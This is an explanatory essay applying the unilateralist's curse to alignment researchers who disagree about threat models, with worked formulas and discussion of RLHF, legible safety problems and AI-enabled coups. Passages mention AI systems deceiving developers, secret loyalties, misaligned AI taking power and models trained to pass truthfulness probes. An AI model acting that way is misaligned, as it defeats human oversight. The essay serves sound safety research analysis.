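# Does the unilateralist's curse apply to alignment researchers who disagree about threat models, priors or values?

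## What is the unilateralist's curse, and what does it assume?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to launch too many harmful projects when any member can launch one alone and acts on her own estimate of its worth. It can happen even when everyone means well. Suppose five alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what their designers intend, each discover the same training method, which makes AI systems easier to steer but also more capable. Any of the five could post it online. Four think publishing it would do more harm than good, because careless developers would use it to build stronger systems sooner. The fifth thinks the gain in control outweighs this harm, so she publishes the method, and it becomes public even though the other four held back.

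Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) gave the problem its standard form in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, a group working on an HIV vaccine accidentally creates a strain that spreads through the air. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one member mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. In the paper's terms, this is a unilateralist situation, in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil a project whatever the others think. The member who discloses the discovery may be right. But when nobody coordinates, the person with the most favourable opinion of a project always decides whether it goes ahead, and the most favourable of several opinions is more likely than a typical one to be too favourable.

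### The model

Each of N agents could carry out the project. The project's true value, V*, is its net contribution to the common good, so V* is negative if the project does more harm than good. Nobody knows V*. Each agent has an estimate equal to V* plus a random error d, and she goes ahead if her estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, so knowing one agent's error wouldn't help predict another's. F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, so F(x) is the probability that an error is x or less.

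Now take a harmful project, with V* below zero. An agent mistakes it for a good one only if her error is large enough to lift her estimate above zero, that is, if d is greater than −V*. The probability of this is 1 − F(−V*), and the probability that she correctly holds back is F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N agents hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore

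P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that V* = −1, so that the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is roughly 0.84. A single researcher would then publish with probability 16%. With four researchers the probability that somebody publishes is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. (Bostrom and colleagues describe the figure as passing 50% at four agents; their formula gives 49.9%.) The individual researchers are exactly as careful in the group of five as the one working alone. The same formula gives these results for other cases:

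| Number of agents | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |

So the curse is worst for mildly harmful projects, and a small group will usually avoid a terrible one. But *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), the working paper that preceded the article, proves that P approaches 1 as N grows, even for a terrible project. The only exception is when errors have an upper limit and the project is too bad for any possible error to make it look good.

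The group rarely misses out on a good project. If V* = +1, it loses the benefit only when all five researchers wrongly hold back, which happens about once in ten thousand times. The curse arises because the group in effect acts on the highest estimate. When V* = −1, the highest of the five estimates is on average about 1.16 above the truth, which makes it slightly positive. If the researchers averaged their estimates instead, the result would be above zero only about 1% of the time.

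### The winner's curse, and the mirror case

The reasoning comes from auctions. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces it to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who wrote in 1971 about bidding for drilling rights. If the oil under a tract is worth the same to every company, and the companies' experts are right on average, some experts will still guess too high and some too low. The company whose experts guessed highest tends to win the auction, and so tends to pay too much. Thaler and Imas (2025) write in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* that the auctions the companies won "were not a random sample of the bids they submitted."

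Economists say that such a tract has a common value, meaning that it is worth the same to every bidder and only their estimates differ. *The quest for the perfect auction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives the example of a raw diamond that several dealers want only for what the cut stones will fetch. A thing has a private value if its worth really differs from person to person, as with dinner with a celebrity. The unilateralist's curse has the same structure as a common-value auction, except that the unilateralist wants to do good for everyone rather than gain something for herself, and must decide whether to act at all rather than how much to pay.

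The curse also has a mirror case, in which any one agent can block a project that needs everybody's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The outcome then depends on the most pessimistic estimate. If V* = +1 and each of five members blocks whatever looks harmful to her, the probability that someone blocks a beneficial resolution is again 58%. Some vetoes reflect national interest, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, and the model does not describe those. The mirror case matters for alignment researchers because refusing to take part can also be a unilateral act, as when one person withholds her signature from a safety agreement that needs five.

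Bostrom and colleagues' remedy for both cases is the principle of conformity. It applies to someone who is acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation, and it tells her to become less likely to act alone, or to block alone, by as much as it takes to remove the group's expected bias. They describe three ways of doing this:

- The agents can deliberate, sharing their data and reasoning in the hope that their estimates will converge.
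- Each agent can adjust her belief, by asking what the project is probably worth on the supposition that hers is the most favourable estimate in the group.
- Each agent can keep her belief and defer in action, leaving the decision to the group or to one person in it.

### What the model takes for granted

The 58% figure depends on several assumptions, some stated in the main text of the 2016 article and others only in the endnotes to the working paper.

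**The agents share an aim.** They all want to promote the common good but, as Bostrom and colleagues write, "simply disagree about the contribution of the initiative" to it. A 2013 endnote puts this more formally, saying that they share "a single utility function", meaning that they would rank every outcome in the same order. Some later writers use the name more loosely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, and derives the result that those most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest incentive to race, provided that they trust their own safety work more than their rival's. That danger may well be real, but it comes from competition between parties who each want to get there first, and it would remain even if nobody made any errors of estimation.

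**One true value.** V* is the same number for all the agents, and it does not depend on who carries out the project. If a cautious laboratory would release the training method with safeguards and an anonymous poster would release it without them, those are two projects with two values. The assumption that all the agents share one V* is weaker than it looks, because Bostrom and colleagues leave open what the common good consists of. They say it depends partly on the wellbeing of all persons and other morally significant individuals, and they allow that the distribution of wellbeing might count too, and perhaps things with a value of their own. Two researchers could each sincerely aim at the common good but understand it differently, and so have a different V* in mind.

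The model assumes that the researchers' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same faulty forecast, they would all be wrong together. If their errors were identical, the group would behave like one person, and the probability of publication would fall from 58% to 16%. Independence also matters in more refined versions of the model. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that the analysis of rational agents fails without it.

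The model assumes that errors are centred on the truth, meaning that agents overestimate a project's value as often as they underestimate it. The group's bias therefore does not come from any bias in its members. If researchers were habitually optimistic about their own methods, even one working alone would often publish something harmful, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Habitual caution would make publication less likely, but the probability would still grow with the size of the group. If all five researchers underrated the project by half a unit on average, the probability that at least one publishes would be 29%.

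**Naive action** means that each agent goes ahead whenever her own estimate is positive, without allowing for the fact that others have looked at the same project and held back. Fully rational agents would allow for this and require a higher estimate before acting. The best evidence Thaler gives that people often don't is about bidders. Bazerman and Samuelson ran 48 auctions of jars worth $8 each among business students. The students' mean estimate was only $5.13, but the mean winning bid was $10.01, so the typical winner lost about $2 even though the students tended to guess low. In another experiment, construction managers who bid for contracts for a living did no better than students. They seem to have avoided the mistake in their own trade by using rules of thumb that they could not apply in the laboratory. None of this was about publishing research, but it suggests that intelligence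 and experience do not by themselves produce the right correction in an unfamiliar setting.

### Four reasons to disagree

These assumptions can fit real cases poorly. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries acquire the bomb, but they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a security elite, and that breaking it was worth the risk. Bostrom and colleagues give this as an example of unilateral action, and say it is perhaps too soon to judge whether it was a mistake. Random error seems a poor explanation for why the staff disagreed with the four governments. The staff had a different view of where the danger lay,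 and quite possibly they also cared more about public scrutiny.

Alignment researchers can likewise disagree about a project for several reasons, including four that challenge different assumptions.

The researchers may disagree because they have different evidence. One has run an experiment that the others have not seen, and another has heard how a competing laboratory would use the method. Economists call a piece of private evidence a signal, and a signal can mislead. The model describes this kind of disagreement best, but the assumption of naive action is strained here. A researcher who knows that her four colleagues have signals she lacks ignores useful information if she acts on her own estimate without adjusting it.

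Researchers may have different priors. A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering the evidence in question. Suppose one researcher starts out 5% confident that advanced AI systems will escape human control, and another starts at 50%. Both then see a result that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the first moves to about 17% and the second to 80%. They remain far apart even though both reasoned correctly from the same evidence. This strains the assumption that errors centre on the truth, since a prior is not a measurement of V*, and the priors in a research community need not average out at the right answer. Different priors also make it harder to work out how to adjust one's belief in the light of other people's. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Robert Aumann's theorem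 that rational agents with the same priors cannot knowingly disagree, and they concede that "the assumption of identical priors, in particular, is problematic." Their worked example of belief adjustment nonetheless gives all the agents the same prior. In a 2013 endnote, they acknowledge that actual agents probably have different priors, and that allowing for this would require a far more complex model.

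Researchers may have different threat models, meaning different accounts of how AI would cause a catastrophe and so of which work would prevent it. A researcher who expects AI systems to deceive their developers will welcome a method that makes the systems easier to steer, but one who mainly fears what people will do with obedient systems may not. Researchers who share a threat model will also share its mistakes, so their errors are not fully independent. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) argues that rare and extreme risks leave little data, so conclusions about them depend heavily on models; different actors then reach very different views, "and the curse bites harder." It gives future artificial intelligence as an example. The formula partly supports this. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles, the probability that at least one of five researchers launches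 a project with V* = −1 rises from 58% to 84%. But that calculation assumes each researcher's error is independent. If the five belong to two schools of thought, and everyone within a school makes the same error, the probability is 52% even with the doubled standard deviation. Whether differences between threat models make the curse better or worse therefore depends partly on how many separate opinions there are.

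Finally, they may have different values. One researcher might accept a small risk to future generations for a large benefit to people alive now, while another would refuse, even if they agree on every probability. This directly challenges the assumption that they share an aim, and therefore the assumption that an action has one true value.

It can be hard to tell from researchers' choices which of these disagreements they have. *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that a decision depends on probabilities multiplied by utilities, so one can rescale both together without changing any choice. Suppose one researcher gives misuse of the training method a probability of 10% and counts it as a loss of 100, while another gives it 50% and a loss of 20. Both expect a loss of 10, and both will publish only if they expect a larger benefit. The essay adds that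 people usually do mean different things by probability and utility, so the difference between the two researchers is real. But a colleague who knows only that both held back would have to ask for their reasons to detect it.

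## How can the same alignment research be good on one threat model and bad on another?

An alignment project can make one kind of catastrophe less likely and another more likely. Its sign, meaning whether it does more good than harm, then depends on which danger is real. Take again the training method that makes AI systems easier to steer, and suppose for simplicity that exactly one of two threat models is true. On threat model A, catastrophe comes from AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, and the method helps to prevent it. On threat model B, catastrophe comes from people who misuse obedient systems, and the method helps those people. If publishing the method gains a when A is true and loses b when B is true, a researcher whose credence in A is q expects publication to be worth

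q·a − (1 − q)·b

She favours publication when q·a exceeds (1 − q)·b.

Let a = 10 and b = 20. A researcher with a credence of 0.8 in A expects 8 from the possible gain and −4 from the possible loss, for a total of +4. A researcher with a credence of 0.4 expects 4 and −12, for a total of −8. They agree about what the method does and how much good or harm would follow on each threat model, and they want the same thing. They differ only in their credences, yet one would publish and the other thinks publishing would be a bad mistake.

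The credence at which a researcher breaks even is b/(a + b), or two-thirds in this example. It falls as the possible loss shrinks:

| Credence in A | a = 10, b = 20 | a = 10, b = 10 | a = 10, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −14 | −6 | +0.4 |
| 0.4 | −8 | −2 | +2.8 |
| 0.6 | −2 | +2 | +5.2 |
| 0.8 | +4 | +6 | +7.6 |

In the last column everyone favours publication, although their credences differ as much as before. So researchers with different threat models will often agree about a project that is useful on one model and useless but harmless on the other. They disagree about whether a project is good or bad on balance only when it could do enough harm to put the break-even point between their credences.

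### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

One well-documented dispute of this kind concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate an AI system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the system to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defends that work against critics who thought it had done more harm than good.

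Christiano did not expect simple RLHF to be enough. People can't always judge the consequences of what an AI system does, and a system might behave well until nobody could stop it. But he thought it would be hard to work productively on those problems before somebody had put a basic solution into practice. More ambitious proposals need the same ingredients, especially a way for a system to learn from human judgements that are expensive to collect. Building RLHF would also let researchers see which predicted failures really happened.

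His critics replied that RLHF makes AI systems more useful and therefore more profitable, which brings dangerous systems sooner. One commenter estimated that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had recently released, had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano thought the convenient chat interface mattered more. He also thought OpenAI could have achieved much the same by training the model on examples of good conversations, and that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually.

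The two then tried to quantify their disagreement. The commenter said the $10 billion was out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, or 2–5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while the commenter guessed eight to sixteen weeks. These were rough guesses, but the two were now disagreeing about a difference of a few months at most, rather than about whether RLHF had mattered. Christiano estimated the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at a few days.

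Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that developing something sooner makes a difference even if somebody else would have developed it later, and that the size of a harm has to be compared with the benefits. In the formula, too, a positive b does not by itself make a project harmful.

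Even if the critics and Christiano had agreed on the number of weeks, they might still have disagreed about how much a week matters. Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, because only then can they study the failures directly. On that view, losing a week early on does little harm. He also doubted that holding back RLHF would have gained much time, because he thought people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster once they realised their mistake.

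Researchers who think that alignment depends on slow theoretical progress place much more value on early time. They reject a common defence of research like Christiano's, that it advances safety more than capabilities. That defence draws on differential technological development, the idea that we should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. But some work can't be done in parallel. Suppose that safe AI requires many experiments, which separate teams could run at once, and four theoretical discoveries, each of which builds on the last and takes six years. If dangerous AI is 25 years away, the theorists will finish with a year to spare. Now suppose that a project completes half the experiments but brings dangerous AI forward by two years. Measured in hours of work, it has advanced safety far more than capabilities, but the theorists will now run out of time a year before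 the last discovery.

The arithmetic is sound, but alignment may not require such a chain of discoveries. If it mostly requires experiments on advanced systems, the same project would do more good than harm. The dispute about RLHF is therefore partly about how research works and partly about how AI is dangerous.

Similar reasoning applies to publishing interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. Such research could help outsiders catch a deceptive model or help developers build more capable ones. A published method could also become less reliable if developers train models against it. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined developers using a probe, which checks a model's internal activity for signs of truthfulness, and rewarding the model whenever the probe detects them. The commenter expected this model to score better on the probe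 than an otherwise identical model trained without it, because training would have adapted the model to the test. A researcher who expects developers to use probes only for inspection therefore has reason to publish a good one, while a researcher who expects developers to train against it may want to withhold it.

### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, extended the argument about RLHF to safety research generally. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow an AI system's release until they think the problem is solved. One example is the risk that a system would help terrorists build biological weapons. An illegible problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so leaders may well release the system without a solution. Solving a legible problem removes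 one reason to delay release, which leaves less time to find and solve the illegible ones. Work on legible problems may therefore do little good, or even do harm. Wei Dai thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

This reasoning implies that whether a project is beneficial or harmful can change over time. Work on an obscure problem may help at first, but once leaders understand the problem, solving it may lead them to release AI sooner while other problems remain hidden. Wei Dai advises researchers to watch for this and change direction when it happens, though institutions and careers tend to keep people on the same work.

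The formula fits the argument if A is the claim that companies will release their systems whether or not the legible problem is solved, and B is the claim that they will wait for a solution but overlook other dangers. Solving the problem prevents harm if A is true, but uses up time if B is true. Several people who replied to Wei Dai doubted B. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". This is weak evidence against B, because it shows how one customer responded to one embarrassing failure, not what a company would do about a problem that could kill many people. Wei Dai answered such doubts by limiting his argument to problems that really would hold up a release.

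Other replies questioned which problems belong in which group. One commenter suggested that many practical safety problems are legible to safety researchers but not yet to executives. If so, people working on them are already doing what Wei Dai recommends. The commenter thought people might also disagree about whether the other problems would become obvious to leaders on their own as AI improved. Another commenter was suspicious of any argument that we should avoid improving something because other people will respond badly. Wei Dai replied that the usual argument against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable system does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

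Wei Dai also considered that Christiano might reply that some legible problems are steps towards illegible ones, so that nobody could reach the harder problems without first doing work like RLHF. That would be a good reason to work on legible problems, but it depends on a factual claim about which discoveries lead to which. One reader said the post made them care slightly less about protection against AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. If Wei Dai is wrong about how leaders behave, that change was for the worse. In a follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), Wei Dai suggests persuading decision-makers that there are probably important problems they can't see, which would avoid some of the difficulty.

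### Obedient AI and the seizure of power

Suppose researchers find a way to make AI systems reliably do what their operators want. This is reassuring if the main danger is that AI will escape human control, but less so if the main danger is that operators will misuse it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, sets out the second threat model. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could replace these people, and that obeyed one person or a small group, would remove that check. Leaders might also build systems with secret loyalties, or keep the most powerful systems for their own use. In *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post announcing the report, Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025) compare this threat model with the more familiar one. In both, superhuman AI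 seizes power, but in the familiar one the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself, while in the other it seizes power for a small group that controls it. Making AI more obedient helps to prevent the first outcome but can contribute to the second.

The conflict could arise over an ordinary design decision. In a scenario from Forethought, a leading AI company trains a system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want further ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would reduce productivity. The system will therefore follow legal but unethical instructions, such as to build secret loyalties into the next generation of AI. A researcher who thinks misaligned AI is the greater danger might still prefer this system to one that decides for itself when to disobey.

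Writers disagree about how much obedience is desirable in AI systems. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* argues that solving the technical alignment problem requires systems that carry their users' intentions sensibly into new situations, but not systems that love humanity or are incapable of following harmful instructions. *The alignment trap* raises the question of who would control such systems, since any government or company powerful enough could use the same methods. But anyone who trusts an AI to refuse a dictator's orders is trusting it with a great deal of judgement about human values and government, as *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* points out. A commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* also objected that giving AI systems good values of their own seems irreversible, and that nobody is wise enough to choose those values.

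None of this shows that alignment research is harmful overall. The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that it probably is, because it makes AI systems easier for malicious people to control. Yum's main example was language agents, AI systems that use a language model to plan and act. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agreed that alignment research could make misuse easier but thought Yum had made the wrong comparison. Yum listed good and bad things that aligned AI might bring, such as better cancer detection and more surveillance. Most of these would come anyway. Kirk-Giannini argued that we should instead ask how much an alignment method changes the probability and value of each outcome, compared with letting AI research continue without it. Yum's list also left out the possibility of a misalignment catastrophe, although preventing one is the main reason to do alignment research.

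This comparison works even if both threat models are partly true, as they may well be. Suppose that an alignment method would cut the risk of a misalignment catastrophe from 10% to 6%, but raise the risk of a catastrophic coup from 3% to 5%. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the method does more good than harm, because it removes four percentage points of risk and adds two. If a coup would be three times as bad, the added risk counts as six points and the method does net harm. These figures are invented, but they illustrate what each side would have to argue. Yum supported his conclusion partly by noting that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, as when a translation program makes a comical mistake with someone's name. Kirk-Giannini answered that people who fear a catastrophe are worried about much more capable systems, which could pursue unintended goals competently.

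Alignment research is not responsible for the whole risk of a coup. Forethought thinks this risk exists whether or not alignment succeeds, since plotters might rely on a system that only appears to obey them and later takes power for itself. Several of Forethought's recommendations would plausibly help on both threat models. Auditors looking for secret loyalties might also find goals that nobody intended, and security that stops executives from tampering with a model would also make tampering harder for a misaligned AI. However, a researcher who fears that competition will lead to careless work may welcome a plan to merge the leading AI companies into one project, while Forethought warns that a single project would make a coup significantly more likely.

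The dispute over obedience has continued. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) note in *The importance of AI character* that documents such as Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and OpenAI's model spec have drawn attention to how AI systems should behave. In the forum version, *AI character is a big deal*, they write that the risk of extreme concentrations of power depends partly on whether AI systems refuse to help with coups, but they don't claim that an AI should always choose the ethical action over the obedient one. When the forum version was discussed on LessWrong, one participant suggested that another saw little point in any work except preventing misalignment because the other thought an AI takeover was so probable. The first participant thought there was a real possibility that alignment would be fairly easy, and that it was reasonable for some people to plan for it. The two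 disagree about q, but b is small because work on AI character may be wasted if alignment turns out to be hard, but would not be dangerous.

Other people disagree about which outcome would be worse. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, suggests that future AI systems may meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Davidson presents this as a rough research note. Someone who accepted it might oppose making AI more obedient even if they thought an AI takeover was more likely than a human one.

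### Threat models are claims of fact

A threat model is a set of claims about what will happen, such as whether AI systems trained in a certain way will deceive their developers, or whether a company will delay a release because of a known danger. These claims are true or false regardless of what anyone believes, so when researchers disagree about a project only because they have different threat models, at least one of them is mistaken about the world. If they also agree about how good or bad each outcome would be, the project has a single true value, V*, as in the standard model of the unilateralist's curse. In the first example, V* is +10 if A is true and −20 if B is true.

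It doesn't matter for this purpose that nobody can find out which, because a judgment can be mistaken even if nobody can show that it is. Companies bidding for an oil tract can't find out beforehand what it holds either. The winner will eventually discover its mistake, but alignment researchers may not discover theirs, which makes their mistakes harder to correct. A catastrophe might show that a threat model was right, but a project's value also depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody will observe. When Christiano and his critics were arguing about RLHF, ChatGPT had already come out, but they still disagreed about what would have happened if OpenAI had trained it differently.

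The future may also depend partly on chance. Perhaps an AI system trained in a certain way has a one-in-three chance of becoming deceptive, and nothing about the present settles whether it will. V* is then the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their real chances. V* also depends on how other people behave, as in Wei Dai's argument, where a project's value depends on how leaders would respond. Publishing a method may therefore be good this year and bad next year. Publishing at each time has its own V*, and researchers can be right or wrong about each one.

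Some threat models are too vague for this. "People will misuse AI" is compatible with almost any outcome, and two researchers who disagree about it may have different situations in mind. They would need to say who would misuse which systems, how, and whether the project would make a difference. The figures in the dispute about RLHF were useful because a claim that the method brought AI forward by eight weeks is specific enough to be roughly right or wrong. Without them, the parties could have gone on disagreeing about whether RLHF was "important".

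The standard model also assumes that errors centre on the true value, which can fail even when a true value exists. Suppose B is true, so V* = −20. The researcher with a credence of 0.8 in A values publication at +4, which is 24 too high, and the one with a credence of 0.4 values it at −8, which is 12 too high. Anyone who gives A any chance will overestimate the project. If A is true instead, anyone who gives B any chance will underestimate it. In either case the errors are all in the same direction, unlike the independent errors in the formula for the curse, which scatter around the truth.

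The way the group ends up acting does carry over. Imagine five researchers whose credences in A are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. With a = 10 and b = 20, they value publication at −11, −8, −5, −2 and +4. Only the last, who is most confident in A, will publish, but one person is enough to make the research public. She may be the most wrong of the five or the most nearly right, and the other four's restraint doesn't by itself tell her which.

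### Telling beliefs from stakes

Restraint is hard to interpret because researchers with different beliefs and values can make the same choice. Suppose one researcher gives A a credence of 0.5 and thinks that publishing the method would gain 10 if A is right and lose 20 if it is wrong. She values publication at 5 − 10, or −5. Another researcher gives A a credence of only 0.3 but thinks the gain and loss would each be 10. He values publication at 3 − 7, or −4. Neither publishes, though she thinks misuse would be worse than he does, and he thinks it is more likely to be the real danger.

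The difference matters when somebody tries to change their minds. Suppose that new evidence about deceptive AI raises both of their credences in A to 0.6. He now values publication at +2 and favours it, but she values it at −2 and still doesn't. Suppose instead that their credences stay the same, but a new safeguard limits the possible loss to 5. Now she values publication at +2.5 and favours it, while he values it at −0.5 and still doesn't.

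Researchers who discuss a project should therefore state their credences and their stakes separately. Bets can help with the credences. In the discussion of RLHF, one commenter offered to bet that Microsoft's Bing chatbot would keep failing much worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it without RLHF. People can take opposite sides of such a bet whatever they think about the dangers of AI. But nobody could collect on a bet that AI will kill everyone, so bets are useful mainly for the smaller claims that a threat model depends on.

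Estimates of stakes can also mix predictions with values. A researcher who rates the harm from misuse at 20 may mean that it would harm a great many people, which is a prediction, or that she gives unusual weight to that sort of harm, which is a value. Describing the effects first in ordinary units, such as lives or weeks, helps separate the two. Christiano and his critic did this when they compared estimates of how far ChatGPT had brought AI forward. But Christiano also thought that hearing the wake-up call a week sooner was not a major harm, and might even be a benefit. Two researchers who agreed on the number of weeks would still need to ask each other how much good or harm each week did, and why.

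## When is other researchers' restraint evidence against a project?

A researcher who wants to publish a method can often ask her colleagues why they are holding back. Sometimes she can't, because she doesn't know who else has discovered the method or because describing it to them would spread it. She then has to interpret their silence. It is evidence that publication would do harm if they would have published had their evidence been favourable, but not if they would have held back whatever they had seen.

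### Judging the project as if nobody else will act

Suppose again that five researchers have each discovered the training method, and that none of them knows what the others have decided. If any of the other four publishes it, the method will be public whatever the fifth researcher does. She is decisive, meaning that she alone settles the outcome, only if all four hold back. So she should ask what publication would be worth if the other four had decided against it. She doesn't have to know that they have, or even think it likely, because her choice has no effect in any other case.

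If her four colleagues publish whenever their own evidence favours it, this supposition is evidence against the method, because all four would hold back only if their evidence were unfavourable. Bostrom and colleagues take this reasoning from auctions. A rational bidder knows she will win only if everyone else thought less of the item, so she bids what it would be worth if she won. Economists call this bid shading.

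Bostrom and colleagues also calculated how much more cautious agents should be in a group than alone. In their example, the true values of projects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so good projects are as common as bad ones. Each agent measures a project's value with an independent error, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and acts if her measurement is above a threshold that all the agents share. The best threshold is 0 for a lone agent, 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

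The 1 is the measurement at which an agent has no preference between acting and holding back, so only a higher measurement would justify acting. If an agent with a measurement of exactly 1 were alone, she would expect the project to be worth 0.5, because in this example half of a high measurement is luck on average. Supposing that the other three measurements are all below 1 lowers her expectation to about 0.

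If four agents act naively, at least one launches a project with V* = −1 about 50% of the time. A threshold of 1 reduces this to 9%, but it also makes the group miss more good projects. If V* = +1, four naive agents all hold back less than 0.1% of the time, while four agents using the threshold all hold back about 6% of the time. The threshold is worth using because it gives the best average result across all the projects the group might encounter.

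An agent who wants to calculate her threshold needs to know how many others could act, how large their errors tend to be, and that they are using the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this calculation, partly because the value of a real project can seldom be expressed as a single number. Someone who can't do it can still ask whether she would favour the project if she knew everyone else had looked at it and declined.

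### Why rational researchers would randomise

The same reasoning applies to juries. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modelled juries that must be unanimous to convict, so that any one juror can prevent a conviction. A juror whose evidence points to innocence may reason that her vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, and that they probably wouldn't do so without evidence of guilt, so she may vote to convict too. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that when jurors reason this way, a unanimity rule can make it likely both that innocent people are convicted and that guilty people are acquitted, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

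The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* applies their result to researchers deciding whether to publish a paper. In its example, the paper is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and each researcher receives an independent signal that is correct with probability p. They all think publishing a bad paper is as serious a mistake as withholding a good one, so each favours publication if the paper seems more likely to be good than bad.

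Suppose that all n researchers act on their own signals. One of them has a favourable signal, and she supposes that she is decisive. The other n − 1 must then have unfavourable signals, so the probability that the paper is good is

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2))

With five researchers and signals that are 75% accurate, p/(1 − p) is 3, and the probability is 1/(1 + 27), or 3.6%. She should hold back, even though her own signal is favourable and she has heard nothing from the others. With three or more researchers, the probability is always below 50%. It is therefore not an equilibrium for everyone to act on her own signal, because a researcher could do better by changing only her own strategy.

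Universal silence is not an equilibrium either. If everybody always held back, their silence would not be evidence about their signals. A researcher with a favourable signal should then publish, since the signal is right 75% of the time. But the others could all reason the same way, which would make their silence informative again.

In the post's solution, researchers with unfavourable signals hold back, and those with favourable signals publish with a certain probability, which is about 15% if there are 15 researchers and signals are 75% accurate. A researcher who follows this strategy stays silent 89% of the time if the paper is good and 96% of the time if it is bad, so her silence is only slight evidence that it is bad. But the silence of 14 such researchers divides the odds that the paper is good by three, which exactly cancels one favourable signal. Someone with a favourable signal who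 supposes that she is decisive therefore puts the chance that the paper is good back at 50%. She is then indifferent between publishing and holding back, so she is willing to leave it to chance.

Rationality only partly protects these researchers. If all 15 acted on their own signals, the probability of publishing a bad paper would be 99%. Randomising reduces it to 43%, but they also fail to publish a good paper 18% of the time. On average they are wrong 30% of the time, compared with 25% for one researcher acting alone on her own signal. Adding more people hardly changes this. The probability of publishing a bad paper approaches 42%, and that of missing a good one approaches 19%. The post calls such groups "still rather lousy". A majority vote among the 15 would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

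The results also depend on the stakes. In the earlier example, publishing the training method would gain 10 if it is beneficial and lose 20 if it is harmful, so a researcher should publish only if her credence that it is beneficial is above two-thirds. A very large group of rational researchers with that threshold would publish a harmful method 18% of the time and withhold a beneficial one 54% of the time.

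In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) proved a more general result about agents who can't communicate. If they have the same preferences and are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, the best strategy that they can all follow is an equilibrium. The equilibrium is weak, however, if the strategy involves randomising. One of the 15 researchers could publish every time her signal was favourable, instead of 15% of the time, and the expected result would be just as good, so she has no reason to keep to the strategy. Yet the result would be much worse if everyone abandoned it. Armstrong adds that agents with different roles could plausibly do better. Here, letting one chosen researcher decide for all 15 would reduce the error rate from 30% to 25%.

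Alignment researchers with different threat models are not identical in Armstrong's sense, since they may react differently to the same evidence. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* claims in a footnote that different priors are not quite enough to restore the original result about naive agents, especially if the signals are accurate. This is plausible if the priors differ a little, but if they differ a lot, some colleagues' restraint may not be evidence of anything they have seen.

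### Who would have acted on favourable evidence?

Neither the post nor Bostrom and colleagues work out an example with very different priors, but doing so requires only Bayes' rule. Suppose one researcher has a favourable signal and her four colleagues have all held back. Her prior is 50%, each signal is 75% accurate, and the stakes are equal, so anyone with a credence above 50% favours publication. The four colleagues act naively on their own credences.

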